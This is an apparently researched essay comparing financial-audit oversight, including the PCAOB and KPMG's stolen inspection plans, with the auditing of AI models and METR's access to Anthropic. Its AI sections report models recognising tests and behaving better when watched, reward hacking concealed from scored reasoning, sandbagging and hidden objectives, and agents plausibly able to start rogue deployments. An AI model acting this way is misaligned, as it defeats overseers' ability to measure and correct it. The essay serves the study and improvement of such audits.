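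Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, such as poor training or too little review by senior staff. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, these criticisms stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. If it doesn't, the board publishes them. In 2011, Deloitte became the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms published, from an inspection report dated 2008. The threat of publication gives audit firms an additional reason to fix problems. Banks normally lack this incentive because their examiners' findings stay secret even if the bank leaves them unresolved for years. The drawback is that the public never learns about problems that an audit firm fixed on time, including any that had already affected its audits.

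### The theft of the inspection plans

Inspectors don't tell firms far in advance which audits they will examine. In 2013 and 2014 they found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they checked, and the firm wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought confidential inspection plans. His former colleagues at the PCAOB, one of whom hoped for a job at KPMG, later passed on more lists of audits due for inspection.

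The list that arrived in March 2016 was especially useful because, although KPMG had already signed the audits, firms then had 45 days to assemble their final files. Senior staff secretly organised new reviews of the bank audits on the list, and in some cases improved the papers or did work the original team had left out. Inspectors who opened those files would have seen better work than KPMG normally did.

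The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported being tipped off about a coming inspection. KPMG dismissed the people involved and informed the authorities. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the stolen plans and over staff who cheated on training exams. That same year, a jury convicted a former KPMG partner and a former PCAOB employee of wire fraud. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that a government agency's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud laws, which weakened the legal theory behind the convictions.

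The PCAOB has since decided to cut the time for assembling files from 45 days to 14, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). That leaves less time to improve a file, but a firm that has the list early can still put its best people on the chosen audits.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency fell from 46% in 2023 (American Accounting Association, 2025) to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (Jha). At the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), it fell from 20% to 8% in 2025.

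Kramer doubts that the firms improved so quickly. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. If inspectors checked about 64 of its audits each time, the standard error of the difference is √(0.165 × 0.835 × 2/64), or about 6.6 percentage points, so a fall of 23 points is far too large to be chance. Kramer calculates the odds of a chance fall this large at 1 in 6,000. This assumes that the audits were comparable in both years, and a change in how inspectors chose them could explain part of the fall.

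Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. Under President Trump, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the law keeps these exchanges secret. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date, which could mean that some firms had findings removed. Kramer admits that this is speculation. Rates also fell from 52% to 18% at smaller US firms with annual inspections, so favouritism towards the Big Four can't fully explain the drop, though more lenient inspections of all firms could. An audit committee could ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, because firms may tell their clients.

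The board also plans to focus its inspections more on firms' quality control systems, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. Bramwell, in *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*, cites a Financial Times report that this could mean less attention to individual audits. But the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that using firms' own risk assessments could allow more audit inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). If inspectors do move from audits to quality control, more of their criticism will be in the part of the report that the law keeps secret.

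In June the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In November it approved the final version of its five-year plan, in which it promised to be more open about inspection findings, and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

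### The company pays its own auditor

An auditor who upsets a client may lose the fee. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work there, so it had a lot to lose by objecting to Enron's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore moved the choice of auditor from managers to an audit committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the fee. The Act also banned auditors from selling their clients most kinds of consulting, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

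The evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors is mixed. Clive Lennox, in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often had they made the opposite decision about changing auditors. This suggests that companies chose auditors partly to avoid bad news. But Mark DeFond and colleagues, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), found that US auditors who earned more from consulting for a struggling client were no less likely to warn that it might fail. Auditors also have reason to stay independent because they could damage their reputation or be sued by investors if they don't.

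Inspections seem to improve audits. Some foreign companies with shares listed in the United States used auditors in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared these companies with foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often reported doubts about a client's survival and serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that auditors are tougher on paying clients when inspectors may read the audit files.

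Esther Duflo and colleagues ran the best experiment on how auditors are paid, using pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

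The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Auditors in Gujarat also had less to fear from inspectors and lawsuits than American accountants do. US rules already provide for repeat checks through the PCAOB, but each company's directors still choose the auditor and agree the fee. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so no single company can punish it by refusing to pay.

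## How much access it takes to audit a learned model

An accountant can test an estimate by examining how the company produced it, making a separate one, or waiting to see what happened. Bank validators use much the same methods to check a loan scorecard. These methods depend on someone being able to read the model, knowing its purpose, and eventually seeing whether it was right. A large language model often meets none of these conditions, and some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers have begun to measure how much auditors can learn with different levels of access. They have found that more access helps a great deal with some questions and hardly at all with others.

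### Where the usual checks stop working

A validator who doubts the 9 points a credit scorecard assigns for a late payment can ask the developers to justify them. An auditor can't question a language model's individual weights in this way. In a design review, the auditor can examine the training data and methods, but these give only a rough idea of how the finished model will behave.

Validators can also test each of a scorecard's few inputs in turn, but a language model accepts any text, and a small change in wording can affect its behaviour a lot. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start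 of the prompt, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but an auditor who used only the first prompt would have formed a quite different view of Fable 5.2 from one who used only the second.

Back-testing can't assess the risk of rare catastrophes, because there is no run of past outcomes to compare predictions with. An auditor can count failures in tests instead, but a test with no failures only limits how high the failure rate could be. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 3,000 conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.1%. A model could pass that test and still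 fail 100,000 times a day in a product that handles 100 million conversations a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange when one model has many uses. The validator at the invented bank could approve the scorecard for branch customers only, but an AI company may sell the same model for tutoring, programming and controlling robots. A fault may appear in only one of these uses or with one kind of user. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden faults in 56 models to compare auditing methods. One fault was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would probably miss it.

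### Models that recognise a test

A credit scorecard produces the same score whether a validator or a loan officer uses it. A language model may behave differently in an audit, because many models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares traditional alignment tests, which look for conduct the developers did not intend, with real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the tests. In simulated deployments, which imitate ordinary use, the rate stayed within 2.6 times that in real conversations. An outside auditor would find it hard to build a convincing simulation without real conversations, which the company holds and may withhold for privacy reasons.

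Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks that required either a single answer or step-by-step control of a simulated robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they expressed suspicion of a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of the robot episodes. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, and the model suspected a test half the time, a tester would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5% when the rate in real use was 39%.

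But the suspicion of being tested may not have been the cause, and *SayDo* finds no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that the environment was a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then reasoned that it was probably expected to pour, and poured. Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models that reasoned explicitly about being tested took fewer covert actions, and took more when researchers removed that reasoning. To run this kind of experiment, an auditor needs some control over the model's reasoning or activations.

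Auditors may need more than summaries of a model's reasoning. *SayDo* found no sign of evaluation awareness in the summaries that Claude Fable 5.2 provides, although one added line in peralice cut the same model's shortcut rate by about four-fifths. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. Across the whole peralice benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited the flaws in a more ordinary programming task, so its low overall rate could partly reflect how recognisable the other tests were.

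Auditors can't simply measure evaluation awareness and subtract its effect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of models could change depending on which model had written the transcripts meant to represent real use. Prompts that worked well for measuring one model's awareness did little better than chance on others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. Readers therefore learn very little from a finding of "no evaluation awareness" if the auditor doesn't explain how they tested for it.

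### When training changes the evidence

A model's raw reasoning is among the most useful things a company can show an auditor. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help an evaluator tell a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses or underperforms. But its value depends on how the company trained the model, as one of Google's training runs illustrates.

Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and a model can learn to get a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when the scoring also covers the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, words connected with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with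 cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it would take 126 at the end. It would mention 80 of them, down from 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11. An auditor who relied on the model's reasoning would therefore report an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

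This run was small and did not feed into any product, so it can't show how common the problem is. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the drop.

Two models can therefore produce equally clean reasoning, one because it takes few shortcuts and the other because training taught it not to mention them. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the training records or an independent check of the solutions. A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning is also a concern. According to Cheng, Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew at its release because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

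### Access, data and compute

Auditors need data and compute as well as access, though companies and auditors tend to argue only about access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three. They measured data by the number of queries the auditor could put to a model, and compute by the size of the program that analysed the responses. This program, called a probe, was a small neural network that learned from cases with known answers. The researchers trained it 64 times for each combination of resources, changing the data samples and the random starting point.

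A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In each task, the probe first received only the model's answer. It then also received the scores or probabilities behind that answer, and then the activations of the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
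| Auditor's question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
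| Adjustable numbers in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers were tiny networks that took five inputs and output a yes or no. The number after each language model's name is its count of weights in billions.

In the fairness task, one input was membership of a group, and the probe estimated the gap in approval rates:

gap = |P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)|

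The researchers trained some classifiers to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently, so that the gaps varied widely. Moving from the fewest queries to the most cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least medium size. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

To estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates, an auditor mainly needs many answers from the model, because the gap depends only on those answers. Suppose an auditor submits 50 applicants from each group, and the model approves 30 from one and 20 from the other. The estimated gap is 0.20, but its standard error is about 0.10, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.40. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the standard error would be about 0.01.

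In the manipulation task, the auditor asked about one input and a dishonest developer returned the model's response to another. The developer picked a similar input on which the model reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would give a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

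A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because either answer was plausible. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details of the input that later layers lose, which helps the probe detect a swap. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

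A developer willing to swap answers might also forge the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, because the forged activations would have to be consistent across many layers, but they didn't test it. An auditor with a working copy of the model, like a bank's validator, can avoid the problem by running the queries itself.

For lie detection, the researchers used existing transcripts in which the language models judged whether statements were true. Each model was told either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. One hidden layer improved its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times as large gained at most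 0.035.

### Trading queries for access

Goyal and colleagues plot their results as level curves, which join combinations of resources that give equal audit quality, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height. If *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) is the best score with access *a*, *n* queries and compute *c*, the 0.90 curve contains every combination for which *P* = 0.90. The average results for lie detection give four points on such a plot.

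| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Suppose an auditor needs a score of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts are more than enough. A company that would rather keep its activations private could offer 3,000 transcripts instead, and the auditor would do nearly as well. But if the auditor needs 0.95, no number of transcripts tested in the experiment is enough without the hidden layer. In the manipulation task, extra queries can't replace deeper access, because they don't help a probe that receives only yes-or-no answers.

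The tradeoff between access and data also depends on the model. With only the text of the replies, scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could replace access to hidden layers. A regulator who based an access rule on results for Gemma would give Mistral's auditors too little access.

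These high scores apply only to the kind of lie in the probe's training data. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something after a user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the scores slightly worse. Beyond about 560 transcripts, adding data also tended to lower the scores. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be missing when a model lies for another reason. An auditor of a new model doesn't know what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work.

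Two of the three tasks used classifiers with as few inputs as the five-line scorecard, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. The probes also needed training cases with known answers, which an auditor of a new model may not have. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same resources. But the scores are too high in one respect, because the level curves use the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor can't know which run came closest to the truth. The experiment also left out weights, training data and internal documents, and the probes couldn't adapt their questions to earlier answers.

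### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues tested human auditors with an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a secret fault and other people try to find it. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues report that teams succeeded with access to the weights and training data, while the team that could only query the model failed.

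One team's failure is only weak evidence for white-box access, although the game is often used to support it. The organisers also provided the weights and training data together, so the result doesn't show which was more useful. A team that found signs of the objective in the training data might hardly have needed the weights. The organisers couldn't simply rerun the game with the same people, because the teams now knew the answer.

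Sheshadri and colleagues describe several follow-ups. Jordan Taylor and colleagues hid sandbagging models, which deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after a round of training. The agent identified the subject of the training far more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. This method requires an earlier version of the model, which companies may save but customers rarely see. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams in the original game with AI agents, which can play again without remembering the answer.

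*AuditBench* extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 faults. The faults include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their fault from example conversations, and half from made-up documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess, by either a milder or a stricter method. The auditor was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

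| Auditor's tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor began, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box, but they did better than chat only when a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts, not when the auditor had to write its own. Making a model write the user's next message was particularly good at exposing the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. That model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor something to follow up. None of the white-box tools helped with that fault.

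White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost 4 points. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. An auditor who tested a method on the easy models would therefore overestimate how well it works on harder ones.

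Sometimes the auditor failed to use a clue from the model's internals. One tool breaks activations into recognisable themes. In a model that faked solutions to programming tests, it found themes connected with competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The attempt to make models more honest backfired by leading them to confess to faults they didn't have.

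The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one might get more from these tools. The faults were also planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults arising during ordinary training may be harder to find in a model's internals. Their white-box tools only read or adjusted activations. The auditor couldn't retrain the model or see its training data, both of which could reveal much more.

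### The black-box argument since 2024

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. Many techniques needed deeper access, but auditors with different levels of access had rarely competed against each other. Later experiments support their claim on manipulation and sandbagging. The claim was too broad on fairness, since an auditor with enough queries can measure a gap in approval rates from the model's answers alone. On hidden faults, the 2025 game supports their view, but *AuditBench* is evidence against it, at least for tools that read activations.

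*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued for black-box audits later that year. It noted that they work on any kind of model, an advantage that has held up well because the value of hidden layers varied from one language model to the next. It also claimed that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if the model can recognise a test or the company reports its model's answers dishonestly.

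*AuditBench* gives companies little excuse to offer auditors only a chat window. Its best tools count as black-box because they use only text, but using them can involve writing the beginning of the model's reply or making the model write as the user, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A company could allow both without revealing any weights or activations.

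## METR's assessments inside Anthropic

An auditor at a real AI company has to negotiate for access, whereas the researchers in these experiments chose what access to give their auditors. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has negotiated repeatedly with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In October 2025 METR was reviewing a document that Anthropic had written about itself. A year later, six METR staff members had access close to an employee's. METR also became freer to publish its conclusions, but Anthropic kept control over much of the evidence.

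### Reviewing the company's own argument

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR the full and redacted drafts, along with other unpublished material. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

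A reviewer who has both drafts can check whether the passages missing from the public version were important to the argument. But the reviewer still sees mainly the evidence the company thought worth collecting. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It again read an unredacted report, and it published separate reviews of the February version and the revised March version so readers could see what had changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence generally clear, but notes that more analysis would help in some places. METR accepted that the risk was low but worried that the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence about its behaviour.

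METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. According to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR further unpublished material, and METR also used some non-public information from an earlier review.

Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

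METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

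Anthropic agreed to revise the public report, and METR published its review of the original version alongside a review of the expected revision. METR could therefore criticise an argument in public and get Anthropic to change it. But it had not yet published an assessment of Anthropic that started from its own questions.

### Four companies in one report

METR had been planning such assessments since at least November 2025, when it proposed regular reviews of whole companies in a progress report (METR, 2025). Most evaluations cover one model shortly before its release. But a company's staff may use a model for months before customers see it, and some models are never released, so an evaluator who waits for releases can miss the riskiest period.

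METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

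The report examines whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

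Some of the evidence came from an earlier visit to Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, which let METR directly test a safeguard it would otherwise have known mainly from the company's descriptions.

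METR had the final say over the public report, and none of the four companies had the right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections. Under some earlier arrangements, it had to submit evaluations to a company for approval.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. A listed company, by contrast, must report its auditor's resignation. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

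METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An accountant would also leave out a weakly supported criticism, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend because customers and governments would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

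Access did not widen steadily after this. In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly by sending it tasks through the API, with a little extra information from Anthropic. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of its abilities. Relying partly on trends and the extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

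### The fight over publication

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and to let evaluators work inside AI companies. He wrote that the evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later.

In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, three weeks after Amodei's promise. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

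Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. The two sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms that its promise did not yet apply to every evaluator.

A new firm could easily misread a test result, so Anthropic has some reason to check the firm's drafts. But it could check them without having a right to approve them. When METR sent out its draft in May, the companies could point out errors but could not stop publication.

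The companies also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, ideas included having a company's staff watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could make employees reluctant to tell an evaluator about a problem. A ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets and inhibit employees less, but it would be difficult for a small organisation with few qualified staff.

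Companies have some reason to fear leaks. In March, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used a large amount of its credit, according to METR (2026). In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

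METR published its own terms on 14 October. A company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information, which it does in a redaction statement at the top of a report. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day. The resulting arrangements differ mainly in what the company can do to a report.

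| Arrangement | Company's power over the report | Evaluator's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Some earlier METR evaluations | Approve the report before publication | Depended on the company's approval |
| Frontier Risk Report | Leave silently; redact non-public facts | Publish without approval; note important redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Redact non-public facts | Publish conclusions; say whether they depend on redactions |
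| Newer firms at Anthropic | Review and sign off the report | More limited |

Other laboratories already gave evaluators stronger terms. Under one contract that Reuters saw, laboratories let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, according to Stan.

### Six people with employee-like access

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic would therefore give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

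Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their analysis. Working on company equipment should reduce the number of confidential files METR has to keep on its own systems.

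An evaluator with this kind of access can follow up on an odd internal test result by looking for earlier results and finding out who ran the tests, without having to know in advance which file to request. The OCC's examiners at JPMorgan had the legal power to do this in 2012 and failed to use it, so access helps only if the evaluators are curious and have enough time.

Anthropic likened the METR team to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position.

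| | Resident examiners at a large bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Agreement with the company |
| Size | About 65 from the OCC at JPMorgan in 2012 | Six |
| Interviews | Can be under oath | Voluntary |
| Findings | Secret, and the bank must fix the problems | Public after redactions, and advisory |
| Funding | Government agency, partly from fees on banks | Donations, plus free use of the company's models |

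METR is better placed than a bank examiner to inform the public, because it can publish a serious finding while Anthropic is still operating normally. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not read its examiners' findings before the bank failed. But METR has no power to make Anthropic fix a problem or restore access it has withdrawn.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. In October it was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. These newer evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights than METR. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

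### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Much of the concern about AI companies is that their models now help build better models, which could then help even more. Measuring how far this has gone requires internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed public result so far of METR's access to Anthropic. METR did most of the work before the October announcement.

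The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It could see scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, but METR got more data than it had expected.

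METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The speed-up is a ratio of two growth rates:

speed-up = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR estimates that the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

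Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its recent speed-up look larger than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

After also considering its interviews and the rest of the internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff disagreed somewhat. Progress could be slower on messier work, where success is harder to define.

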